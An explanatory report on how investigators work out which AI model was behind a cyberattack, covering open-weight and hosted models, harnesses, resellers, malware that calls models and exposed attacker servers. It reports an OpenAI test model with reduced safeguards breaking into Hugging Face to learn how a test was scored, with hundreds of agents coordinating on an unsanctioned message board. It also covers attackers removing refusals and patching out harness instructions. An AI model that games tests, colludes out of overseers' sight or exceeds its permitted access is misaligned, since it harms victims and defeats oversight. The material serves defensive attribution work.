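# Which AI model was behind a cyberattack? Open-weight models, hosted models and the limits of attribution

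## What there is to identify: the model, the route to it and the safeguards

Model attribution means finding out which artificial intelligence (AI) model someone used in a cyberattack. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, including computer code and commands for other machines. Attackers use them to write deceptive emails and malicious software, and in some cases to carry out the steps of an intrusion. Reports of such misuse grew more frequent and more detailed during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

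Investigators start from log entries, leftover files and network traffic, because they rarely see the model at work. A model that a company runs on its own servers can leave much the same traces as one that the attacker downloaded for free. The difference matters because a company can close a customer's account and give its records to the police, but nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

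### Weights, hosts and harnesses

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in files, which can be large. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released two models under the name V4. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, put its download size at 865 gigabytes, compared with 160 for the smaller V4-Flash. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without further involvement from DeepSeek.

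The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most developers don't release the training data and code. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it over the internet through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The host can log and block users' requests.

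There are finer gradations of release, but the important step for attribution is making the weights public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that before this step a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the service down. Afterwards, the developer can do none of these things to the copies in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can no longer trace a particular misuse back to its source. The framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models, so this admission comes from a firm with good reason to defend open release.

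A model can, however, be both open-weight and hosted, because the first term describes who may have the weights and the second describes where the model runs. On the day it released V4, DeepSeek offered the models on its chat page, through its API and as a download. Other companies can host the downloaded weights. The chip maker NVIDIA lists a later version under DeepSeek's name on its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page, but serves it through NVIDIA's own service. The cloud company DigitalOcean states that what customers submit to the models it hosts is never sent to the model's creator, unlike a request made directly to DeepSeek. If police establish that a DeepSeek model was used and ask DeepSeek for the records, the company may therefore have none.

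Running the largest models on one's own hardware is expensive. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that hardware restricts most local users to small models, which are typically weaker than the best hosted ones. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But an attacker can rent machines from a cloud company, so one who used a large model may still have run it privately.

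A model on its own only takes in text and returns text. It can produce a request to run a command, but other software has to run it. That software, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. A model and a harness together make an agent. Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing models, distinguishes between model, harness and product in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The distinction matters if investigators find Claude Code, a programming harness from the American developer Anthropic, on a seized computer. The glossary describes Claude Code as tightly coupled to Anthropic's own Claude models, but DeepSeek advertises its V4 model as working inside Claude Code, and DeepSeek's service accepts requests in Anthropic's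 format. Finding Claude Code therefore identifies the harness but provides only a lead on the model.

### Three questions in "which model?"

The question of which model was behind an attack covers the model itself, how the attacker reached it, and what had happened to its safeguards. Evidence that establishes one of these often leaves the others uncertain.

A model can be identified at different levels of detail. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a study of methods for recognising models from their responses, distinguishes between a model, a model family and a deployed agent configuration (a model with its particular instructions and tools). Knowing the family may not settle whether the weights are public. OpenAI keeps GPT-5 proprietary, but in August 2025 it released two models for download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A model name in a log may not show which model was used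 either, because the host decides which model each name refers to. When V4 came out, DeepSeek was sending requests for its older "deepseek-chat" name to V4-Flash, and it planned to retire the old name that July.

The access route may be the attacker's own account, a stolen account, a reseller, a third-party host or the attacker's own hardware. Resellers make the model especially hard to identify, because buyers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to proprietary models, often in countries the developer does not serve. The reseller uses its own credentials with the developer and does not disclose where it sends requests. The researchers found 17 such services, 15 of them run by individuals with no transparent identity. They tested 24 endpoints (a model as sold by one service)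 from three of the services by comparing their responses with the official model's, and 11 failed the identity check. Such checks are probabilistic and the result covers only three services, but it means a buyer's belief about the model is weak evidence, since an attacker who bought access this way could honestly name the wrong one.

Safeguards can be part of the model or of the service that hosts it. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights. Hosts filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for abuse, but these protections are not included when someone downloads a model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without changing the weights.

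Removing safeguards, by contrast, changes the model's weights, usually through fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several demonstrations, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since tried to make open weights harder to tamper with, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it uncertain how well this works against real attackers. MAIAM also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed protections from a proprietary model through the fine-tuning service that its provider offered to customers. Evidence that safeguards were removed therefore suggests an open-weight model but does not prove it.

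An attack that succeeded with a model's help is poor evidence of a jailbreak, because the model may have had no safeguards to bypass. The nonprofit SaferAI recorded no refusals when it tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An attacker who gave GLM-5.2 such tasks would not have needed a jailbreak. Even a well-guarded model may help without anyone bypassing its safeguards, since defenders also search networks for weaknesses and a single request can look innocent.

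### One intrusion by six routes

In a hypothetical attack, an agent scans a hospital's web server, finds an unpatched flaw, writes a short program to exploit it, and copies a patient database. At least six arrangements could produce the same commands to the server, and therefore the same hospital logs.

| Route to the model | State of the safeguards | Who may hold records of the use | Who could stop the use |
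|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model, attacker's own account | In force, but the requests did not trigger them | The provider: account and payment details, perhaps prompts and outputs | The provider |
| The same, after a jailbreak | Bypassed | The provider, perhaps including the jailbreak itself | The provider, if its monitoring catches what the model did not refuse |
| The same model, through a stolen key or a reseller | In force or bypassed | The provider, but under the name of the key's owner or the reseller; a reseller may know its customer | The provider, the key's owner or the reseller |
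| Open-weight model through a host | Trained refusals, plus whatever the host adds | The host; the developer only where it is also the host | The host |
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware, perhaps altered | Trained refusals at most, perhaps removed | The attacker; a cloud company has a rental record if the machine is rented | Nobody at a distance, unless a cloud company switches off a rented machine |
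| Unreleased model inside a laboratory | As the laboratory sets them, perhaps reduced for a test | The laboratory | The laboratory |

Hosts differ in what they keep. DigitalOcean does not store inputs or outputs unless the customer turns on a monitoring feature. Hugging Face states on its *Security & Compliance* page that its service for passing requests to other hosts stores neither the request nor the response. Terms also change. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Less than three months later, CX Today reported the end of that requirement in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but DigitalOcean's terms, which the company last checked on 10 November, still list mandatory 30-day retention for Fable 5.1. An investigator therefore needs the terms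 that applied to the specific model and platform on the day of the attack.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider's records can mislead because they include a complete transcript but name the key's owner, who is a second victim. An open-weight model run on private hardware presents the opposite problem, a lack of records. De Gregorio (2025) observes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the activity goes unrecorded and that the user can disable watermarks, the hidden marks that might otherwise tie an output to a model. The only remaining evidence is whatever the attacker's machine holds, which investigators may never obtain.

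The laboratory route would have seemed far-fetched before July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own internal tests, which it had run with reduced safeguards, and named an internal-only research model, IM1, as the principal driver. The intrusion involved no customer account or public download. An outsider who compared the traces with every model on the market could not have found the right match, because IM1 was not on the market.

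A seventh route would be to steal a proprietary model's weights and run the model on the attacker's own hardware, with no provider watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Attacks that mix models are probably more common. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that an attacker can divide the work among models from several providers, and each provider then sees only its own part. In the hospital case, one model might have found the flaw and another written the program, so a finding that names only one of them could be correct but incomplete.

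### The model and the attacker

Finding out who used the model is a separate inquiry. Actor attribution identifies the person, group or state behind an attack, and it is much older than language models. For example, investigators did not have to identify a language model to attribute WhisperGate, an operation against Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces the evidence from security companies and intelligence reports to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, although some of the technical indicators overlap with those of another GRU unit, 74455.

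Identifying the model is of limited help in identifying the attacker, and vice versa. Knowing that an attacker used DeepSeek V4 rules out almost nobody, since anyone can download it, and a Chinese model is no sign of a Chinese attacker. A proprietary model used through a paid account is more useful for identifying the attacker, if the payment details are genuine. Knowing which group was responsible does not reveal which model it used, since its members can switch models from week to week.

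AI agents may even make the attacker harder to identify. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents imitated the documented habits of known hacking groups. Agents with the same training and tools left the same scan patterns and login attempts, whichever group they were imitating. These were simulations, but according to the paper, real attackers' traces will also converge if they adopt such agents. That would affect governments, which base sanctions, indictments and diplomatic protests on identifying the attacker.

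How much someone needs to know about the model depends on why they want to identify it. A victim can start closing the security hole and finding out what the intruder took without knowing the model. But if the model was hosted, a company may have a step-by-step transcript of the intrusion. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates such logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI. Knowing whether the model was hosted also helps the victim judge what to expect next, since closing an account interrupts an attacker who depends on it but not one with a private copy.

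A provider wants to know whether its own model was used and, if so, whether the safeguards failed or someone got round the account checks. It can then repair the safeguards or tighten the checks, and close the account. Providers ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind, and about 42,000 bans reversed on appeal. Anthropic also handles law enforcement requests for data, which can cover the content of conversations as well as account details.

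For a regulator, the route to the model often matters more than the model's name. An attack through a stolen key is a reason to look at account security and has little bearing on whether developers should publish weights, even if the model is open-weight. A court needs the most detail, because it has to connect a particular party to a particular harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone has altered an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. "Probably a DeepSeek model" might be good enough for a regulator's statistics, but it would not help a claimant much in a lawsuit against a host, because several companies serve the same weights and the attacker may have used none of them.

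## Judging from the victim's own records

The first evidence after an intrusion usually comes from the victim's systems. Web servers log the requests they receive, and security software on each machine records which programs ran, what commands they carried out and which files they changed. Intruders also leave things behind, such as scripts, new user accounts or a web shell, which is a file that lets them run commands on a web server remotely.

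Victims almost never have the attacker's prompts or the model's replies. The harness usually runs on a computer that the attacker controls, so only the resulting commands reach the victim. Malicious software that contacts a model from the victim's own machine is an exception. Even the commands can be misleading. The *Synthetic APTs* experiments set AI attackers against AI defenders. In 8 of the 10 runs on a simulated company network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the tool that the defenders used to manage their machines, and sent commands through it. Those commands would look like routine administration to someone reading the logs.

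An investigator can use these records to try to work out whether a program carried out the steps, whether a language model was directing that program, and which model it was. The records are much better evidence of automation than of which model was involved.

### Person or program?

People need time to read a result and type the next command. When dozens of commands arrive a second apart, or requests come at even intervals all night, a program is almost certainly sending them. Several tasks running at once are weaker evidence of automation, because a team can divide up the work and one person can leave jobs running in the background.

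This conclusion is easy to reach but rules out little, because attackers have used programs to scan networks and guess passwords for decades. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines 14 days of logs from one small web host to see what ordinary internet scanning looks like. The host ran a handful of low-traffic sites, one of them devotional, and still received probes for AI-related services and passwords, which a program can send without using any AI.

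### Script or language model?

In autumn 2026, an intruder broke into the German web host Mittwald through a flaw in its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which let customers connect AI assistants to their hosting accounts. The flaw exposed session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in, and the intruder compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, wrote that the attacker appeared to have used AI tools, because the logs showed gaps of only seconds between some steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the company gave no other evidence of AI. Mittwald did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from conventional scripts, which are also fast. In *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the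 security engineer Marc David (2026) also found no proof beyond the timing.

The company's own timeline is consistent with a person using a script. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), the intruder first tested the flaw on 21 October. From 23 October he behaved like a normal customer, set up test accounts and tried some simple attacks. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. A person could have written a script during those six days and then run it against one project after another, with seconds between steps. The use of Mittwald's MCP server isn't evidence of AI either, because ordinary programs can send requests to it even though it was built for AI assistants.

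Meyer may still be right. An attacker in late 2026 could easily have used a model to find the flaw or write the script, and Mittwald may have evidence it has not published. The company promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November. By the 13th, the report was still outstanding and a second attack had hit the company's website. KIberblick states that Mittwald was unable to tell AI tools from ordinary scripts when The Record asked, but The Record's own article mentions only that Mittwald did not immediately respond.

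An example with invented figures shows the weakness in Mittwald's argument. A sign is useful to the extent that it is more common in attacks that use a model than in attacks that don't. Suppose that gaps of a few seconds appear in 90% of intrusions directed by a model and 80% of those run by scripts. An investigator who thought the two equally likely before finding such gaps should then put the probability of a model at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so the gaps are almost no help. If another sign appears in 60% of the model-directed intrusions but only 5% of the scripted ones, finding that sign instead would raise the probability from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 92%.

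Quick, specific responses to unexpected problems are the best candidate for a sign of that second kind. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The intruder got in through a custom web application and was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes the intruder had web shells on three more servers. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists the intruder's responses to failed steps. After failed database logins, the intruder changed accounts, service names and routing. When a small program for reading addresses failed because of differences in spacing and capitals, the intruder repaired it. When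 the servers could not connect directly to an outside machine, the intruder found another server on the network that could, and within minutes was using it as a relay.

A script can try the next password on a list, but it usually can't fix a problem its author did not foresee. A skilled person could make all of these changes, but one person would find it harder to make them at that pace while also collecting data and spreading to other servers, as happened here. A team with tools prepared in advance could also have done it. The attack may also have taken longer than the measured time, which starts at the first recovered command and leaves out any earlier exploration. Microsoft judged that AI had sped up the cycle of failing and trying again, but that the evidence did not establish a fully autonomous attack, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in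 Seven Minutes* (2026). Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026) separates what the security software recorded, such as commands, file operations and database queries, from Microsoft's interpretation of some of that activity as signs of AI.

Code that an intruder leaves behind may also show signs of AI use. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists writing and debugging malicious software among attackers' uses of AI. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*, Microsoft noticed emoji markers and chatty comments in the code of a group it calls Coral Sleet, and considered them consistent with AI assistance. Language models tend to write code like this, but so do some programmers, and an attacker may have copied the code from a public project whose author used a model. An attacker can also easily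 delete comments, or add them to make the code look AI-written.

Even when the comments are genuine, they show only that a model wrote the file. Ankura's *AI-Assisted Threat Actors Accelerate Active Directory and Cloud Attacks* describes an intruder who, in June 2026, used stolen credentials to open a remote desktop session on a Windows server. The intruder then ran an apparently AI-generated script that listed the organisation's users and computers. A model might have written that script weeks earlier for a person who did everything else by hand. A report of an "AI-assisted" attack can mean this or that a model chose each command during the intrusion.

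Unusual persistence is weaker evidence of an AI attacker than it looks. In *Synthetic APTs*, AI agents attacked a simulated military network whose internal barriers kept them near the edge. They made tens of thousands of password guesses and kept repeating scans long after they had run out of promising routes. A person might have given up, but the agents used standard tools such as Hydra, a password-guessing program that anyone can leave running overnight, so a person's attack could leave a similar log of failed logins. Repeated rewriting of the approach to a worthless target would be stronger evidence, because a person probably wouldn't make that effort.

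### Which model?

At the internet provider, Microsoft could identify a harness. The compromised servers were communicating with an outside internet address, where a web page displayed the control console of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). This is much stronger evidence than speed or style because it directly links the attack to a particular piece of software under the attacker's control. But Microsoft says the link "doesn't show how each action was performed", or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

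It also does not identify the model. Neither The Hacker News nor ThreatRoundup names one in describing the link to the console. Harnesses of this kind can generally work with several models, as Claude Code can, and the setting that selects the model is on the attacker's server, which the victim cannot access. The provider's logs supplied an address, but someone then had to check what was running there before the operator replaced the console with a modified version of another harness, ARTEX, under the name "Hounded". An investigator who looked only after the switch would have attributed the attack to the wrong harness.

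Microsoft found seven more similar intrusions, at organisations including a government body, a national rail operator and a university. The intrusions shared a way of labelling tasks, a style of command and a rapid cycle of failure and repair. The task labels probably came from a harness, which has to keep track of the work it assigns. But Microsoft had no console to link to these intrusions, so it did not treat them as confirmed uses of CyberStrikeAI or as the work of one operator.

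A shared harness is also weak evidence of who the attacker is. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which it links to North Korea. Investigators who find ARTEX therefore can't tell from that alone which country to look at.

A victim with neither a console nor a captured machine has little chance of identifying the model. Commands are short and conventional, so two models listing the running programs will often use the same one. Longer scripts show more of a model's style, and a decoy can be built to draw out more text, but ordinary server logs contain very little text written by the model.

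### The Hugging Face intrusion

When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model's own developer identified it. Scroxton (2026), in *Hugging Face 'hacker' was rogue OpenAI model*, reported on 22 July that two advanced OpenAI models carried out the previous week's break-in and that they had been trying to cheat on one of the company's internal tests. The models were identified quickly, within about a week or two, because OpenAI had the records and chose to publish what it found.

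At first the public had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account. The day after Scroxton's report, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency, while the FBI declined to comment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later published a more independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

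Hardly any of this could have come from Hugging Face's logs. The message board was not on its servers. Investigators who counted separate intruders would have been counting agents, and a single model can run hundreds of agents at once. A break-in at a company that stores other people's models would naturally suggest theft or sabotage, and an investigator would be unlikely to conclude from the commands alone that the intruder wanted to know how someone else's test was graded.

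If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators might still have traced the network traffic to computers that the company owned or rented, and from there to OpenAI, particularly with help from the police or a cloud company. But they would have needed OpenAI to confirm that the attacker was an unreleased model rather than an employee, a customer or another intruder who had taken over those computers. Without OpenAI's disclosure, California might have had no defendant for the lawsuit it filed in November over the attack.

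Hugging Face was also lucky that its attacker was a large American laboratory. Such a laboratory keeps detailed records of its tests, which it could use to identify the model, and its reputation gave it some reason to disclose what it found. A criminal running an open-weight model on a private server has no such records and no such reason to disclose the model.

### Recognising attackers by their habits

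Long before language models, investigators compared an intruder's methods with those of known groups. They call these methods tactics, techniques and procedures. A public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, lists the techniques that each group has used, from the way it guesses passwords to the way it moves between machines. A match with a group's entry is one piece of evidence for actor attribution, and *Synthetic APTs* tested how much it is worth when the intruder is an AI agent. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable and patient hacking group, often one that works for a state.)

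The researchers gave the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructions based on the catalogue entries for five groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each imitation attacked two simulated networks, once against each of two AI defenders, for 20 runs in total. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before each attack. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, each taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the better-segmented military network, every run ended in a defender win or a stalemate.

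All the agents started with similar scans and login attempts, and differed only when an attack got further in. The agent imitating APT28, a Russian military group, reused stolen password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) to log in to other machines, while the one imitating the Chinese group APT41 captured passwords as people typed them.

The paper's abstract and discussion draw different conclusions from this. The abstract says the imitations were good enough to be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups", which would make it easy to frame another country. The discussion says the agents' traces looked little like those of the groups they were imitating, and were too generic for defenders to tell them apart.

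The evidence for generic openings is stronger than the evidence for convincing forgeries. The researchers measured the quality of the imitation by the share of techniques in the successful attacks that appeared in the imitated group's entry. That share was 80% (33 of 41) for APT29, which is linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and 55% (21 of 38) for the North Korean Lazarus Group. But many techniques appear in the entries of several groups, so attacks that score high for one group may score similarly for another. A direct test would be to ask analysts who don't know which group the agent was imitating to identify it from the logs. Some of the later differences could also be due to chance, because there was only one run for each combination of group, network and defender.

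The generic openings may not be typical of AI attackers either. Every attacker used the same model, and the main experiments used one harness, built by Alias Robotics, the company that employs most of the paper's authors. The common pattern could come from the model, the harness, the tools or the starting conditions. With only one model, the study also cannot show whether different models leave different traces, which a victim would need to know to identify a model from its logs.

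Actor attribution is still worth attempting, but the results are a good reason to give less weight to familiar techniques, especially in the early stages of an intrusion. None of the agents wrote custom malware, encrypted the channel it used to control the victim's machines, gained entry with a targeted email or tried to cover its tracks, although several of the real groups are known for doing such things. A group's own malware on a server is therefore better evidence than a familiar sequence of scans and logins, even though groups sometimes steal each other's tools.

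## Recovering evidence from malware and attackers' machines

Malware that contacts an AI model while it runs can reveal which model the attacker used, because the program has to contain whatever it needs to make the call. An attacker's computer can reveal much more, since it holds the harness's settings and often a transcript of the attack. Investigators outside the AI companies usually learn a model's name from one of these two sources.

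### Malware that calls a model

Malware written by a model does not necessarily need to contact that model when it runs. Some malware, however, gets instructions from a model while running on the victim's machine. To do this, it needs an address for its requests, the model's name, the prompts and, for most hosted models, a key that identifies the customer's account. Anyone with a copy of the malware can look for these.

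Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described such a program in July 2025, after attackers emailed it to government officials. CERT-UA called it LameHug, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The program sent prompts to Hugging Face's service, specifying Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands, which the program ran to survey the machine and collect documents. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* gives the same model family and host. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) attributes LameHug to Fancy Bear, its name for the Russian military group APT28.

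The evidence for the model is strong. A model's full name on Hugging Face points to a particular set of published files, so it is harder to misread than a name that a reseller can attach to any model. The address shows that the attackers used a host other than Alibaba, but not whose computers ran the model, because Hugging Face also passes requests on to other companies. The keys lead to accounts, but Google judged that the attackers had probably stolen the keys, so the account holders may be victims too.

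The program also contained its prompts, which victims almost never see, but not the model's replies. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but Qwen's weights are public, so an investigator can download the model, run the prompts again and see what kind of commands it generates. With a proprietary model, this would be possible only if the provider still offered the same version and allowed the test.

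In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock also used an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to write scripts to search, copy and encrypt files. It called the model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had seen no attack that used it. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their prototype, which they had uploaded while testing it.

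ESET identified the right model and had warned that the program looked like a proof of concept. But it could not tell from the file who had written the program or whether anyone had used it against a real victim. When a program contains the name of its model, investigators can tell which model it was built to call, but they may still not know whether an attack took place.

The phrase "run locally" also leaves the access route unclear. Ollama points to private hardware, with no customer account and no host keeping records, but it can accept requests over a network. ESET noted that an attacker would not have to put the model on the victim's machine, because the malware could connect to a server elsewhere that was running it. The attacker might own or rent that server. The model name is also weaker evidence than the one in LameHug, because whoever runs Ollama can give any name to any weights,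 including a copy of gpt-oss-20b without its trained refusals.

Both programs used open-weight models. Hugging Face could have stopped LameHug's requests by cancelling the keys, but OpenAI could not have done anything about PromptLock. A regulator who knew only that the malware used an open-weight model would miss this difference.

Attackers can easily remove most of this evidence. They can have the malware contact a server they control, which adds the key and the prompt and forwards the request to the model. The malware then contains only the server's address, so an investigator has to get into the server to find the model's name.

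### Attackers' machines left open

Attackers sometimes start a file server in the wrong folder or leave a control panel without a password, which lets anyone on the internet read what is on the machine. A session log, which records the prompts, the replies and the commands that followed, can tie a model to a particular action. A settings file shows which model the harness would have called, but not whether it did. Scripts and stolen data may contain no sign of a model.

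Four security companies reported evidence of this kind in the second half of 2026. Unit 42, the threat research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described one attacker's server in a report that IT Brew dates to 30 July. In August, Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, reported on a large collection of attackers' prompt logs. CrowdStrike's October report covered four hacking groups, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays WIRED's account of that report. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November, describes a network of 12 agents that one person ran from Taiwan.

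| Find | What investigators recovered | Models | Access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's server | Settings, keys, command history, session logs | DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks; Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax in the settings | DeepSeek's own API; a third-party proxy for Claude and GPT-5.4; Alibaba's API for the rest |
| Cisco Talos' collection | Prompt logs, instruction files and saved "memories" from many attackers | Usually the application only, such as Claude Code or Codex | Mostly unstated; some apparently stolen company accounts and keys |
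| CrowdStrike's four groups | AI infrastructure open to anyone on web servers | Versions of Claude and DeepSeek | A Chinese proxy for one group's use of Claude |
| Acronis' BOSSAI network | The operator's working environment | Commercial models, Chinese open models and altered models | The operator's own machines for the altered models |

An AI agent exposed the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker that Unit 42 reported on. The agent was DeepSeek running in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. When the attacker sent it a command through the messaging service Telegram, it started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which contained the keys, target lists and logs.

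The logs record DeepSeek's actions in a session on 7 May 2026. It selected a flaw in an AI workflow tool, found 84 installations and tried to break into one that was running a vulnerable version. When this failed, the model compared other products and chose a more widely used one. It then sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese installations in its search results and probed roughly 40 of them. Three were running vulnerable versions, but none had a publicly accessible form, which the attack required. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the attacker beyond the initial task.

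DeepSeek's autonomous attacks therefore compromised nobody. The confirmed damage, which included data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 systems, came from separate operations that Unit 42 classes as manual. A model may have helped with those as well. The attacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, full access to the folders where the attack programs were kept. However, the attacker had told Codex to limit what it stored, and Unit 42 found no conversations, so it could not verify that a model had helped. The claim that DeepSeek was used in the campaign is well supported, but it would be wrong to say that DeepSeek stole the data.

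Unit 42 argues that the Western providers' safeguards probably limited how useful their models were and led the attacker to choose a more permissive one. OpenAI partly supported this, confirming that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. The evidence about Claude is much thinner. The recovered history has ten entries in three sessions, all of them model checks, connection tests or a request to install software, so it includes no request for an attack that Claude could have refused.

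The settings list GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, but the attacker reached both through a proxy that could have sent the requests to a different model, as some resellers appear to do. OpenAI's account ban suggests that at least some of this attacker's requests reached OpenAI. Hermes Agent connected directly to DeepSeek's own API, so the attacker never needed the public weights, and DeepSeek could have closed the account.

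The four groups CrowdStrike studied also left their systems accessible, and they mostly used versions of Claude and DeepSeek. A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations in Argentina's health sector, using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but also DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bot Mutiny gives no model versions for the other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking.

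Even these version names may not identify the model that answered. "DeepSeek Chat" resembles "deepseek-chat", the redirected name that DeepSeek planned to retire in July, in the middle of the period that CrowdStrike studied. If that is the name the researchers found, the date of each request matters. The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through a proxy that could fall back on other AI tools, so a setting that specified Opus 4.8 would not show which model answered after the proxy switched.

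The same group used a patch that attempts to delete Claude Code's instruction to take part only in authorised security testing. The patch changes the harness on the attacker's machine but leaves Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's monitoring in place. It is therefore good evidence of intent, but provides little evidence about whether Claude then complied. The groups often got past refusals more simply, by telling the model that the work was authorised.

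Cisco Talos found much the same in prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers used mostly closed models, and that the logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The finding partly reflects where the researchers looked, because these applications mostly serve closed models and leave prompt logs on the user's machine. Talos' case studies describe in detail what attackers asked for, but mostly refer to the system that answered only as "AI" or "the model".

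The cases also show that a log can fall far short of proving that a model took part in a crime. One Turkish-speaking attacker installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines, up to 582 at once. AI was present throughout the attacker's server environment, but the recovered conversations concerned other work, such as repairing a login service, and Talos could not connect them directly to the mining tools. For a French-speaking attacker who collected data from 54 systems, Talos recovered no conversations, only the instruction file the attacker had written for the AI and the resulting tools and output. This is good evidence that a model helped build the tools, but weaker evidence of what it did during the break-ins.

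Other logs may not come from attackers. Talos found one workspace built around a private bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The instructions listed the systems in scope and the payment for each kind of flaw, and the user appeared to be a legitimate researcher. As with PromptLock, the evidence of AI hacking was genuine, but there was apparently no crime.

Among these cases, BOSSAI is the clearest example of an attacker running models privately. The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and Acronis confirmed that the operator breached universities and emergency services providers and stole medical and personal data. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included warnings about cyber law. The operator then switched to running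 "abliterated" models locally. These are models whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. They were less capable and prone to mistakes, and the operator was short of computing power.

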